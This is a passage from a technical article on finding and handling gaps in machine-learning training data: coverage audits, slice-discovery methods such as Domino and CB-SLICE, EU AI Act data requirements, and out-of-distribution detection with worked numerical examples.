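1. The first starts with the most general patterns and makes them more specific. When it finds an uncovered pattern, it skips all of that pattern's special cases.
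2. The second starts with the full combinations and works upwards from the uncovered ones. It gets the count for a general pattern by adding up the counts of its special cases.
3. The third goes down until it meets an uncovered pattern, then climbs to the most general uncovered pattern above it. It can then rule out everything above and below that one.

The first method works well when most gaps are broad, the second when most are narrow, and the third when most fall in between. None is fast on every dataset, because the number of maximal uncovered patterns can grow exponentially with the number of attributes.

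The researchers audited a dataset of 6,889 criminal defendants that the news organisation ProPublica had collected to investigate COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. They checked sex, age group, race and marital status, requiring at least 10 records for each value or combination of values. Every individual value met the minimum, but there were 65 maximal uncovered patterns, 19 of them pairs of values. One of these pairs, Hispanic and widowed, had only two records. Both people had reoffended, so an audit that included the label would also have found no records of widowed Hispanic people who had not reoffended.

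### Ranking the gaps

An audit can find far more gaps than anyone could fill. Asudeh and colleagues audited 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 attributes, requiring at least 50 listings per pattern, and found several thousand maximal uncovered patterns. Only one of these consisted of a single attribute value, and fewer than 40 combined two values. It makes sense to start with these more general patterns because each includes more of the possible inputs.

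Someone who knows the field should first strike out impossible combinations, such as pregnant men in a medical dataset. This takes some care, because some combinations that sound impossible do occur, such as pedestrians on motorways when drivers get out of broken-down cars.

A developer can rank the remaining gaps by multiplying how often each case occurs in use by the harm of an error. Suppose pedestrians at night make up one in 50 of the objects a car encounters and trucks in fog one in 500, and the developer considers missing a pedestrian five times as harmful as missing a truck. Pedestrians at night then score 50 times higher. The frequencies have to come from outside the dataset, for example from trial drives or traffic surveys, because the dataset has few or no examples of these cases.

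An auditor can also check whether a group is missing by chance. Suppose 20% of 10,000 pictures show night and 15% show pedestrians. If the two were unrelated, we would expect about 300 pictures of pedestrians at night, so a count of zero means something about the collection excluded them. Perhaps the camera cars stayed out of town after dark. But if the expected number of pictures of cyclists on snowy country roads at night is only 0.3, the count will be zero about three times in four even if nothing excluded them.

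*Learning Unknown Examples For ML Model Generalization* (Chung, Haas and colleagues, 2018) calls examples that are missing by chance benign and those missing because of biased collection malignant. Collecting more data in the same way helps with benign ones but not with malignant ones. If biased collection has left a dataset with no pictures of pedestrians at night, the developer has to change how the pictures are collected.

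### Whether coverage predicts errors

Asudeh and colleagues tested whether a gap in the COMPAS data causes errors. They trained a decision tree, a simple classifier that applies a series of rules, to predict reoffending. The dataset had 100 Hispanic women. They set 20 aside for testing and included 0, 20, 40, 60 or all 80 of the others in the training data. With none included, accuracy on Hispanic women was below 50%, compared with 76% on a random test set. Accuracy on this group rose as they added more, with smaller gains from around 40. Overall accuracy stayed at 76%.

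The low accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 20 test cases. If the true accuracy were 76%, the tree would get fewer than half of 20 cases right only about 0.3% of the time. The evidence for 40 as a minimum count is much weaker, because each test case changes the accuracy by five points.

Similar gaps can also have different effects. When the researchers removed women of "other races" from the training data, accuracy on them was 39%, but when they removed men of "other races", it was 59%. The researchers suggest that these men resembled the rest of the data more closely. Counting examples doesn't reveal this difference, and the experiments with missing combinations showed that a classifier sometimes handles an empty combination correctly.

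In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) tested coverage scores on images. They trained a network on 9,000 upright MNIST digits and tested it on digits rotated by up to 90 degrees. They described each image by four attributes: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how much ink it has, and its region on a map of what digits look like. To make the map, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. They reduced those numbers to two and divided the resulting square into 25 regions.

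The table shows the share of pairs in the rotated images that were missing from the training data, followed by the network's accuracy. The last two columns give accuracy separately for images whose pairs had all appeared in training and for images with at least one missing pair.

| Rotation | Missing pairs | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, no missing pair | Accuracy, missing pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
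| 15° | 7% | 95% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 5% | 75% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 10% | 44% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 7% | 27% | 31% | 10% |
| 90° | 9% | 17% | 21% | 9% |

Missing pairs can be used to find harder images. At 45 degrees, accuracy was 18% on images with a missing pair and 49% on the rest. But the overall share of missing pairs doesn't predict overall accuracy. The share was 7% at both 15 and 60 degrees, but accuracy was 95% at 15 degrees and 27% at 60.

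Cody and colleagues found a score that rose steadily as accuracy fell. The score was 4% when images were rotated by 15 degrees and 28% at 90 degrees. It measures the share of training pairs that are missing from the rotated images, rather than the share of pairs in the rotated images that are missing from training. A developer can therefore use it to detect that the inputs have changed, but not to identify gaps in the training data.

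Most errors also occurred on images that the audit would have passed. At 45 degrees, about 4,200 of the 5,600 errors were on images with no missing pair, probably because the attributes didn't include the angle of rotation, which was the real gap. Loops and ink hardly change when a digit turns, and in early experiments without the map region, the researchers found no correlation between coverage and error.

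They present their results as a rebuttal of a 2019 critique that found no correlation between coverage and errors on natural inputs. But the critique was about coverage of the neurons inside a network, which is a different measure, so both findings could be right.

Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, extended the work to six small tabular datasets on subjects such as wine and breast cancer. They split the test examples into those a classifier got right and those it got wrong, and again measured the share of training combinations missing from each set. The two shares differed in almost every case, which they take as evidence that coverage can anticipate errors.

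The difference may largely reflect how many examples each set contains. The wine dataset has 178 examples, and about 36 of them were used for testing. A classifier with 85% accuracy gets about 31 of those right and five wrong. Even if the errors are random, five examples will miss more of the training combinations than 31 will. The method as described does not correct for this. The researchers also found that the difference grew with accuracy, as we would expect if set size were the cause.

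The best evidence that coverage matters comes from experiments that deliberately changed it, such as the grid experiments by Uselis and colleagues. An audit is therefore a good way to find places to investigate, but a single coverage score predicts accuracy poorly.

### Attributes that nobody listed

The main objection to counting is that an audit can only find gaps in attributes that someone thought to list, as the rotated digits illustrate. A developer who never considers wheelchairs will not notice that the dataset has no pedestrians who use them. This problem has several partial solutions.

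A developer can also look for gaps without naming categories first. A network can turn each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that places similar pictures close together. The developer can embed the training pictures along with unlabelled pictures from use, then look for areas with many pictures from use but few from training. The map of digits was a simple version of this. Cody and Freeman used labels in a more elaborate version to learn spaces where different classes lie further apart. In 10 of 18 comparisons, coverage in the best learned space separated correct from incorrect answers better than coverage in the original attributes did. It did equally well in five and worse in three, all on a dataset of rice grains. These results are probably optimistic, because they used all the data, including the test examples, to learn the spaces.

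An empty region doesn't come with a label, so someone has to look at the pictures from use that fall there and work out what they have in common. An embedding can also hide a gap if it places two kinds of picture together. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues trained a network without automobiles, and it mixed automobiles with trucks, so it would be a poor tool for discovering that automobiles were missing. A network trained on different, broader data is a safer choice.

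**Labelling attributes automatically.** Vision-language models, which are trained on both pictures and text, can answer questions such as "Is it night?" or "Is anyone using a wheelchair?" for every picture. This makes it practical to audit dozens of attributes. The developer can also ask the model to describe pictures collected during use and suggest attributes to add.

Labelling errors matter most for small groups. Suppose a dataset has 2,000 night pictures with no pedestrians, and the model wrongly reports a pedestrian in 2% of them. The audit will count 40 pedestrians at night, which is above a minimum of 30, so the report will not show the gap. Missed examples make a group look smaller than it is. If the model misses as many examples as the strict classifier that Mayilvahanan and colleagues used to select natural images, a group of 50 pictures will look like a group of about 20. The developer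 should therefore check by hand any important group whose count is close to the minimum. The labelling model may also be least reliable on inputs that are rare elsewhere, such as people in dark clothes at night.

**Estimating how much remains unseen.** Chung and colleagues estimate how much a dataset is missing with a method ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet found. The method needs data from several overlapping sources and uses how often the same item appears. If many items appear only once, there are probably many more missing from every source.

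Suppose five business directories contain 1,000 entries for 400 different companies, and 200 of these companies appear in only one directory. The simplest version of the estimate takes the share of entries whose company appears only once, 200/1,000 or 20%, as the chance that another entry would name a new company. The known companies then make up about 80% of the companies the directories draw from, which suggests a total of 400/0.8 = 500 companies, 100 of them unseen. Chung and colleagues use a version that also corrects for some items being easier to find than others. They apply it separately to different ranges of an important attribute to see where the most examples are missing.

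A developer can use the same reasoning for combinations of attributes. If 30 of 10,000 pictures each show a combination that appears in no other picture, then about 0.3% of new pictures from the same cameras should show a combination new to the dataset. But the estimate covers only what those cameras could have recorded. If no camera car drove through a town at night, the estimate doesn't account for the pedestrians missing from those scenes.

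### Classes hidden under other labels

Sometimes the missing class is in the dataset but mislabelled as another class. Zhang, Zhao and Zhou (2020), in *Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns*, describe community health centres that record the causes of coughing and breathlessness. Without a CT scanner, they can't recognise lung cancer, so they record it as asthma or pneumonia. An audit would find plenty of examples of both diseases and no sign of a third. A classifier trained on these records would learn to make the same misdiagnoses.

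Zhang and colleagues propose collecting a new kind of measurement, since more records of the same kind would contain the same mistakes. They first train a classifier that abstains when its confidence is low. If it abstains too often, the developer suspects a hidden class, tries several additional measurements on some of the examples and keeps the one that best reduces errors and abstentions. A person then reviews the examples that are still uncertain and decides whether they belong to an unknown class.

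To save money, the method can drop the worse half of the candidate measurements after each round. With eight candidates and a budget of 240 tests, an equal split gives each candidate 30 tests. Three rounds of 80 tests instead give the eventual winner 10, then 20, then 40, or 70 in total, which leaves more data for training the final classifier. The method assumes that confident answers are correct, so it would miss a hidden class that the first classifier confidently labels as asthma.

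### What laws and standards require

The European Union's AI Act will legally require some developers to look for gaps in their data. The requirement covers high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, developers of these systems must identify "relevant data gaps or shortcomings that prevent compliance" and how to address them. Their training, validation and test data must be "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose and as complete as possible. The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used, as far as the purpose requires.

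Article 10 doesn't specify a minimum count or a method. A developer could reasonably document compliance with a list of attributes based on the intended setting, the count for each, and a ranked list of gaps. Since several datasets can meet the requirements together, a developer could fill a gap in one with pictures from another.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force a few days earlier postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, biometrics and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

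Article 10 doesn't apply directly to high-risk AI systems in road vehicles. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) places road vehicles in a separate group of products, and under the same site's *Article 2*, only a few other parts of the Act apply to high-risk systems in that group. Article 10 may still affect carmakers indirectly, because the European Commission must take its requirements into account when writing certain vehicle rules.

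Carmakers also follow ISO 26262, an older safety standard for vehicle electronics, which deals with malfunctions and assumes that engineers can specify what each part should do. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, argue that a training set can't replace such a specification, because it is necessarily incomplete and may not represent the possible inputs. They estimate that without a specification, only about half of the standard's verification and testing methods remain usable, even if people can inspect how the software works.

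ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction because a system's abilities fall short, such as when a working camera system misses pedestrians at night. Developers following it reduce the risk from known hazardous situations and search for unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles and includes guidance on specifying, checking and maintaining datasets. An audit can help developers follow both standards by recording which situations the training data covers, but searching for unknown situations also requires driving and testing beyond the attribute list.

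## Searching a trained model's errors for gaps

An audit finds gaps only in attributes that someone thought to list. Once a model is trained, the developer can also look for kinds of picture it gets wrong unusually often. This can reveal a gap nobody anticipated, provided the pictures searched include some from the gap.

### What random testing misses

Suppose a gap accounts for 0.5% of the inputs a model receives in use. The chance that n randomly chosen inputs include none from the gap is 0.995ⁿ, which is 61% for 100 inputs and 0.7% for 1,000. These figures apply only to test inputs drawn from use, because a test pool with the same gap as the training data contains no inputs that could reveal it.

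Even a test that includes the gap may not reveal it. A test of 1,000 inputs drawn from use should contain about five from the gap. If the model gets all five wrong, along with 5% of the others, it makes about 55 errors. Reading only the errors raises the gap's share from 0.5% to 9%, but five errors among 55 are still easy to overlook.

The search becomes easier if the errors cluster. Suppose the developer sorts the pictures into 20 equal groups by appearance. The model is wrong on 80% of one group and 2% of each of the others, but the developer doesn't know which group is the bad one. The model has a 5.9% chance of being wrong on a random picture. If it is wrong, there is a 68% chance that the picture came from the bad group, so the model has a 55% chance of being wrong on the next picture from the same group. If all the groups had the same error rate, that chance would still be 5.9%.

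The search also needs pictures that the model didn't train on. As *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) explains, deep networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, which leaves few errors there to find.

### The black dogs experiment

Lakkaraju and colleagues built a search of this kind and tested it on their example of the white dog that a model calls a cat. They split 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs in half. They kept only black dogs and non-black cats in the training half, and left animals of every colour in the test half.

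The researchers represented each photograph by the small patches of similar pixels it contained, and trained several kinds of model, including decision trees. They searched the test photographs that a model labelled "cat" with more than 65% confidence, and could get the correct label from a person for at most 20% of these. The method doesn't use the model's internals or its training data.

The first step groups the photographs by description. A standard program lists candidate descriptions, such as "contains patch A and lacks patch B". The method favors short descriptions whose photographs resemble one another in both features and confidence, and differ from those in other groups. It repeatedly picks the description that covers the most ungrouped photographs relative to its score on these criteria, until every photograph has a group.

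The second step decides which group to label from next. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines while spending as little as possible on the others. The method labels one photograph from each group, then always chooses the group with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 log N / n)

where n is the number of labels from that group and N the number from all groups. An error earns a reward of 0.8 and a correctly classified photograph −0.2, because each label costs 0.2. The square root is large for groups with few labels, so the method doesn't give up on them too early.

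For example, suppose the method has labelled 50 photographs. Group A has 20 labels and 10 errors, which gives an average reward of 0.3 and a total of 0.93. Group B has four labels and no errors, but its total is 1.20, so the method tries B next. If the next three photographs from B are also classified correctly, the method returns to A.

The full version also gives older results less weight, because the method never labels the same photograph twice, so it can run out of errors to find in a group. If 80 photographs remained in a group when a result came in and 40 remain now, that result gets half its original weight.

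To test the grouping, the researchers measured the entropy of the errors across groups, which is lower when the errors fall into fewer groups. On the pets and three collections of text, the entropy was 32% to 37% lower than when they shuffled the items among groups of the same sizes. A 35% reduction from 5 bits, for example, would be equivalent to going from an even spread over 32 groups to an even spread over between nine and ten.

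The complete method also collected more reward from the pet photographs than the alternatives, which included labelling photographs at random, starting with the model's least confident answers, and choosing the photographs least like the training data. In one illustration, the method sampled heavily from a group of brown dogs and took every photograph from a group of white chihuahuas. It took few from a group of white cats, which the model mostly classified correctly.

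Lakkaraju and colleagues state two assumptions:

- **The errors cluster.** If they are spread evenly over the groups, the bandit can do no better than choosing groups at random.
- **The available features can distinguish the errors from correct answers.** If the features recorded colour but not shape, white dogs and white cats would end up in the same groups. Finding one white dog would then tell the method little about the next photograph, and no algorithm could beat a blind search.

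### From clusters to descriptions

Slice discovery methods start with a set of labelled test pictures and return groups on which the model does badly, often with a description of each. An influential early example is Domino, from Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*. It has three steps:

1. **Embed.** CLIP or a similar model computes an embedding of each picture, in the same space that it uses for text.
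2. **Cluster.** The method groups pictures by their embedding, their correct label and the model's answer. A group might therefore consist of similar-looking dogs that the model called cats. A setting controls how much the labels and answers count compared with appearance.
3. **Describe.** The method averages the embeddings in a group and subtracts the average for the group's most common class. It then finds the phrase whose embedding best matches the remainder. For a group of white dogs, the subtraction should remove "dog" and leave "white".

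Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 known slices in everyday photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. It found 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave the exact name of the slice in 35% of cases. Some slices were rare in training, some broke a correlation the model relied on, and others had many wrong labels. The rare slices are the closest to gaps, but they still made up 1% to 10% of their class.

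For models the researchers had actually trained, CLIP's embeddings beat the model's own features by nearly 15 points on average. The difference was much smaller for slices that broke a correlation. This makes sense, because a model that relies on coat colour has to record it in its features.

Clusters can be hard to interpret, so later methods often label attributes first. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses a GPT model to propose attributes and tag every picture with them. It then checks the error rate for each combination of tags shared by at least ten pictures. This is like the coverage counts in an audit, but it counts errors as well as examples.

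With so many combinations, some will look bad by chance. HiBug2 reported 1,086 error slices for a small network that classified five kinds of bear. A slice counted as an error slice if its accuracy was at least 20 points below the overall accuracy. If the overall accuracy is 78%, ten pictures chosen at random would meet that definition about 5% of the time. The slices also overlap, so several may reflect the same problem.

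Tags also struggle to express relationships, such as "a bicycle partly hidden by a person". Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, use whole sentences instead. Their method is for object detectors and works as follows:

1. A language model suggests situations that could cause errors, such as a bicycle at night. Captions of sample pictures suggest others that are specific to the dataset.
2. A vision-language model answers whether each object fits each description. The method converts the logits for "yes" and "no" into a score between 0 and 1.
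3. The method keeps a description only if errors become more common as the score rises.

To test GH-ESD, the researchers had experts define kinds of error in more than 12,000 images, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching the errors to these definitions. For each known slice, the researchers looked at the ten top-ranked examples in the discovered slice that matched it best. On average, 73% of GH-ESD's examples belonged to the known slice, compared with 63% of HiBug2's. HiBug2's result stayed at 63% with a different language model. GH-ESD returned 102 descriptions, while HiBug2 returned 3,666 tag combinations.

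These scores may be higher than a developer should expect in practice. The researchers replaced every model answer outside the defined slices with the correct one, so the methods didn't have to deal with unrelated errors.

In all these methods, a second model describes the errors, and its description may have little to do with why the first model failed. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts that people can understand, such as "blonde hair", and then predicts the label from those concepts alone.

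CB-SLICE changes the predicted concepts one at a time to find which most affect the label, then clusters the misclassified pictures by their logits for those concepts. It describes each cluster using the concepts that, if changed, would most readily move a picture into a different cluster.

The table shows the share of the ten top-ranked pictures that belonged to a known slice, averaged over the slices in each dataset:

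| Dataset | Domino | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds on land or water) | 62% | 25% | 83% |
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | 64% | 40% | 84% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) | 86% | 50% | 91% |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits to add) | 41% | 50% | 100% |

CB-SLICE's lead on MetaShift is small compared with the variation between runs. The method also needs training data labelled with the concepts behind the failures. If nobody labelled coat colour, it can't identify white dogs as the problem.

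### Whether the methods find planted errors

Researchers rarely know all the weaknesses of a real model, so they can't easily tell which ones a search method has missed. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022), Plumb, Johnson and colleagues addressed this by training networks with deliberate blind spots. Each network's task was to detect whether a computer-drawn picture contained a square. The researchers created the blind spots by giving the wrong label to every training picture in certain groups, such as those with both a square and a circle.

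They then tested four methods, including their own, PlaneSpot. They counted a blind spot as found if a method returned groups that consisted mostly of pictures from that blind spot and together covered most of it. "Mostly" meant at least 80% for the drawings and at least 50% in a second test with photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes.

| Method | Blind spots found in drawings | Blind spots found in photographs |
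|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

Even with the easier standard, every method did much worse on photographs. The methods also did worse when a network had several blind spots, partly because they merged separate ones. Most had more trouble with narrowly defined blind spots, so a rare missing combination is likely to be harder to find.

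Plumb and colleagues also tried to create the blind spots by leaving the groups out of the training data instead of mislabelling them, but the networks did not do significantly worse on the missing groups in any of the 50 test cases. Each group was a narrow combination of five to seven features, such as an orange striped square with text on a noisy background, so the networks had probably seen each feature often enough elsewhere. The result agrees with the earlier evidence that models can sometimes handle a missing combination.

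The success rates in the table are for errors caused by wrong labels. These blind spots were extreme, with accuracy near zero in the drawings, so the methods might find the milder errors from a real gap less often.

Newer evaluations of the same method give different results. On Waterbirds, Domino scored 100% in the tests by Zhang and colleagues and between 53% and 72% in those by Konforti and colleagues, although both looked at the ten top-ranked pictures. One possible reason is that Konforti and colleagues took their validation pictures from the training set, where birds on the "wrong" background are rare. The official validation set does not have this imbalance. If so, a method could do very well on a balanced benchmark and still do poorly on a developer's own data, where gap inputs are scarce. The studies also used different models, and Chen and colleagues note that the field lacks a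 standard benchmark.

### Whether people can use the results

A developer has to understand a slice before acting on it. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed groups of photographs to 15 computer science students and asked them to describe where an object detection model failed. Some groups came from Domino or PlaneSpot, and others were random collections of errors. The researchers then found up to 40 photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 points below its accuracy on the class.

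The descriptions were correct 73% of the time for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The researchers could check 136 of the 180 descriptions, and some of the verdicts may be wrong because an accuracy near 50% measured on 40 photographs has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

Students' descriptions that fitted a group well were no more likely to be correct. Those that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs shown were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of groups from the two methods. The three students who saw each group all gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups.

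Plumb and colleagues give an example of how a group of similar errors can mislead. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A method that returns only the other 10% will produce a set of zebras with people, all misclassified, which suggests that the model always fails on such photographs. The developer should therefore collect new photographs that match the group's description, whether or not the model gets them right, and measure the error rate on those.

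### When there are no real gap inputs to test

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that slice discovery depends on what the evaluation data covers. If the developer has no pictures from the gap, these methods can't find it directly.

HiBug2 also tries to predict further slices where the model may fail. One approach takes a known error slice and replaces one tag with the most similar alternative, so a problem with white dogs might suggest checking cream ones. Another asks a language model which combinations of tags are likely to cause trouble. For the bear classifier, performance was 7.6% lower than overall on slices from the first approach and 18.4% lower on slices from the second. For an object detector, the drops were 64.6% and 18.0%. Chen and colleagues needed pictures of the predicted slices to measure these drops, so if the data has no pictures of a predicted slice, the developer still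 has to find some to test the prediction.

Generated images can provide a first test. A developer can ask an image generator for white dogs, or edit the coats in photographs of black dogs, and run the results through the classifier. Editing has the advantage of changing little besides the coat. The developer can also generate a small batch for each combination that an audit found no examples of, then spend money on real pictures of the combinations that cause the most errors.

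Using generated pictures causes some errors by itself, so the test needs a control. Suppose the classifier gets 4% of real black dogs wrong, 9% of generated black dogs and 46% of generated white dogs. Generation then seems to account for about 5 percentage points of the increase, and coat colour for the other 37. Without the generated black dogs, the developer might attribute the whole 42-point increase to coat colour.

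Someone should also check that the pictures show what the developer requested. The generator may have the same gap as the classifier, and Sethi and colleagues found that diffusion models often draw unseen combinations incorrectly. If a request for a white dog produces a white cat, the classifier is right to answer "cat". A generator may also draw only the most typical white dogs, so a low error rate on its pictures is weak evidence that the classifier will recognize real ones. The difference between drawings and photographs in Plumb and colleagues' tests is a reason to be cautious about artificial images in general.

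### Finding the cause of a bad slice

A model may have a high error rate on white dogs because they are missing from its training data, because they are rare or mislabelled there, or because the pictures are hard to classify. The test labels could also be wrong, so the developer should check those first.

The next step is to look up the training pictures most similar to the misclassified ones. The developer can embed both sets with a broadly trained outside model, list the ten nearest training pictures for each error and look at them. The neighbours suggest a cause:

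| Nearest training pictures | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| White cats and black dogs, but no white dogs | A gap |
| A handful of white dogs | Rarity |
| White dogs with the label "cat" | Wrong labels |
| Many white dogs with the correct label | Difficult pictures, or a shortcut that still works on most of the training data |

An embedding search can miss relevant pictures, so the developer should also search the training data by keyword or tag before concluding that it contains no white dogs.

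In a concept bottleneck model, the concepts provide more evidence about the cause of an error. Konforti and colleagues distinguish errors in reading a concept from errors in combining concepts. In MNIST-Sum, one slice consisted of pairs of 3s that the network added up to 5 because it misread the right-hand 3 as a 2. Better examples of handwritten 3s might fix that. In another slice, the network read both digits correctly as 1s but still gave the wrong sum. The researchers had coloured 90% of the pairs of 1s red, and the errors were on pairs that weren't red.

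The two causes can also occur together. In Waterbirds, the network labelled some landbirds as waterbirds after wrongly predicting that they were medium-sized. Every medium-sized bird beside a lake in the dataset was a waterbird, so the mistake about size put these landbirds in a combination that contained no landbirds.

Comparing several models can also help find gaps. Chen and colleagues found that the worst tenth of slices overlapped by 86% on average among four object detectors, but by only 31% among three image classifiers. They suggest that the detectors did poorly on inherently difficult pictures, while the classifiers' errors depended more on their training data. However, models trained on the same data can share a gap, so shared errors suggest that the pictures are difficult only if the models' training sets differ.

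The most direct way to test whether a gap causes an error is to add a few of the missing examples and retrain. Suppose a model's error rate on white dogs is 46%. The developer adds 30 white dogs to one copy of the training set and 30 dogs of other colours to another, then trains several models on each. If the error rate on white dogs falls to 15% with the first set but only to 44% with the second, the lack of white dogs was probably the main cause. The white dogs used for testing must not appear in either training set.

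The control matters because adding data often helps regardless of what the data shows. When Chen and colleagues added 500 pictures from HiBug2's worst slices to the bear classifier's training data, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 83.9%. Adding 500 random pictures raised it to 81.7%, so more than half of the improvement didn't depend on choosing the right slices.

If the training data already contains some examples of the cases a model gets wrong, the developer can give them more weight instead of collecting new ones. Zhang and colleagues did this for bicycles partly hidden by people in the COCO dataset. The detector's score on a standard measure of bicycle detection rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after further training on all bicycle pictures equally. COCO's training data therefore had useful examples of hidden bicycles, and the problem was too little weight on them rather than a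 gap.

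## Recognising inputs from a gap during use

Audits and error searches can miss gaps, so a system in use also needs to detect inputs that its training data doesn't cover. The usual approach is to score how familiar each input looks and withhold the classifier's answer if the score is too low. Researchers call this open-set recognition when the aim is to reject inputs from classes missing from the training data, and out-of-distribution detection when inputs may be unfamiliar in any way.

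### Scoring an input

If s(x) is the score of input x and θ is a threshold, the system gives the classifier's label when s(x) ≥ θ and answers "unknown" otherwise.

The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, or maximum softmax probability, s(x) = max p(k). Another is the maximum logit, s(x) = max zₖ. They can disagree because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. For example, if one picture has logits of 10, 4 and 2 for cat, dog and horse, and another has 4, −2 and −4, both get a confidence of 99.7%. Their maximum logits are 10 and 4, so a threshold of 7 on the maximum logit would reject only the second picture.

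A system can also measure how far an input's features h lie from those of the training pictures. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe a common version, the Mahalanobis distance:

s(x) = −min over c of [(h − μ(c))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ(c))]

Here μ(c) is the average of the features for class c, and Σ describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. A deviation counts for more if the feature usually varies little. If the features vary independently, a deviation of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the sum for a feature with standard deviation 1, and 25 for one with standard deviation 0.1. A simpler method uses the distance to the nearest training picture.

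*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) introduced OpenMax, an early distance method for deep networks. OpenMax compares a network's outputs for an input with the average outputs for the predicted class, and estimates the probability that the input is an outlier. Bendale and Boult argued that a softmax threshold rejects uncertain inputs rather than unknown ones. But they expected OpenMax to miss some close relatives of known classes, such as an unfamiliar kind of shark.

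The third option is to train the network to reject, using pictures from outside the known classes. The developer can add an "unknown" output and label these outliers with it. Alternatively, a method known as outlier exposure keeps the original n outputs and adds a penalty for each outlier:

−λ × [log p(1) + … + log p(n)] / n

The penalty is smallest when all the labels have equal probability, and λ sets its weight.

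This can harm known classes that resemble the outliers. In *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026) trained digit classifiers with the letters a to m as outliers, including "i" and "l", which look like 1, and "g", which looks like 9. With outlier exposure and a related method, the networks accepted and correctly labelled only 58% to 89% of 1s, depending on the score, compared with over 96% of most other digits. Both methods encourage weak features for outliers, which also weakened the features of 1s. Networks with an "unknown" output performed more evenly across digits.

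### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a wildlife classifier processes 10,000 photographs, and 200 show a species missing from its training data. A person reviews every photograph that the system rejects. The table gives invented results for three thresholds on confidence:

| Threshold | False alarms (known species rejected) | Misses (missing species accepted) | Photographs to review |
|---|---|---|---|
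| 50% | 98 of 9,800 (1%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 158 |
| 90% | 490 of 9,800 (5%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 600 |
| 99% | 1,960 of 9,800 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 2,120 |

If each review costs £1 and each miss costs £10, the 90% threshold is cheapest, with a total cost of £1,500. If a miss costs £50, the 99% threshold is cheapest, at £4,120. But if only 20 photographs show the missing species, the 50% threshold is cheapest even at £50 per miss. The best threshold therefore also depends on how common inputs from the gap are, which developers rarely know.

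Developers can measure false alarms with ordinary validation pictures, but they need pictures of something unknown to measure misses. They can use other unfamiliar pictures, or a class left out in a removal experiment, as stand-ins for the real gap. If the stand-ins look less like the known classes than pictures from the real gap do, they will underestimate the misses.

Research papers often call a miss a false positive, because the system wrongly accepts an unknown input as known. They also summarise performance across all thresholds with the AUROC, the probability that a random known input scores higher than a random unknown one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

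A score can have a respectable AUROC and still miss many unfamiliar inputs. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) compares common scores on six collections of unfamiliar pictures. Maximum softmax probability had an average AUROC of 79% and a false positive rate of 79%, presumably at the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of known pictures. The maximum logit and nearest-neighbour distance did only slightly better, with false positive rates of 78% and 76%.

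### Accurate classifiers and similar classes

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that networks better at classifying known classes are also better at rejecting unknown ones. Across standard small datasets and three training methods, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95. On one dataset with 20 known and 180 unknown classes, the published AUROC for maximum softmax probability was 57.7%. They raised it to 82.7%, mainly by training the network better, and to 83.0% by using the maximum logit instead of the softmax probability. Many specialised methods had therefore looked good partly because researchers compared them with poorly trained classifiers.

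The correlation was weaker among ImageNet networks of different designs, at 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. A medical example is consistent with this correlation. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) describes a model that classified known seizure types with 55% to 74% accuracy. Its AUROC for unknown types was 55% with maximum softmax probability and 64% with a score that combines all the logits.

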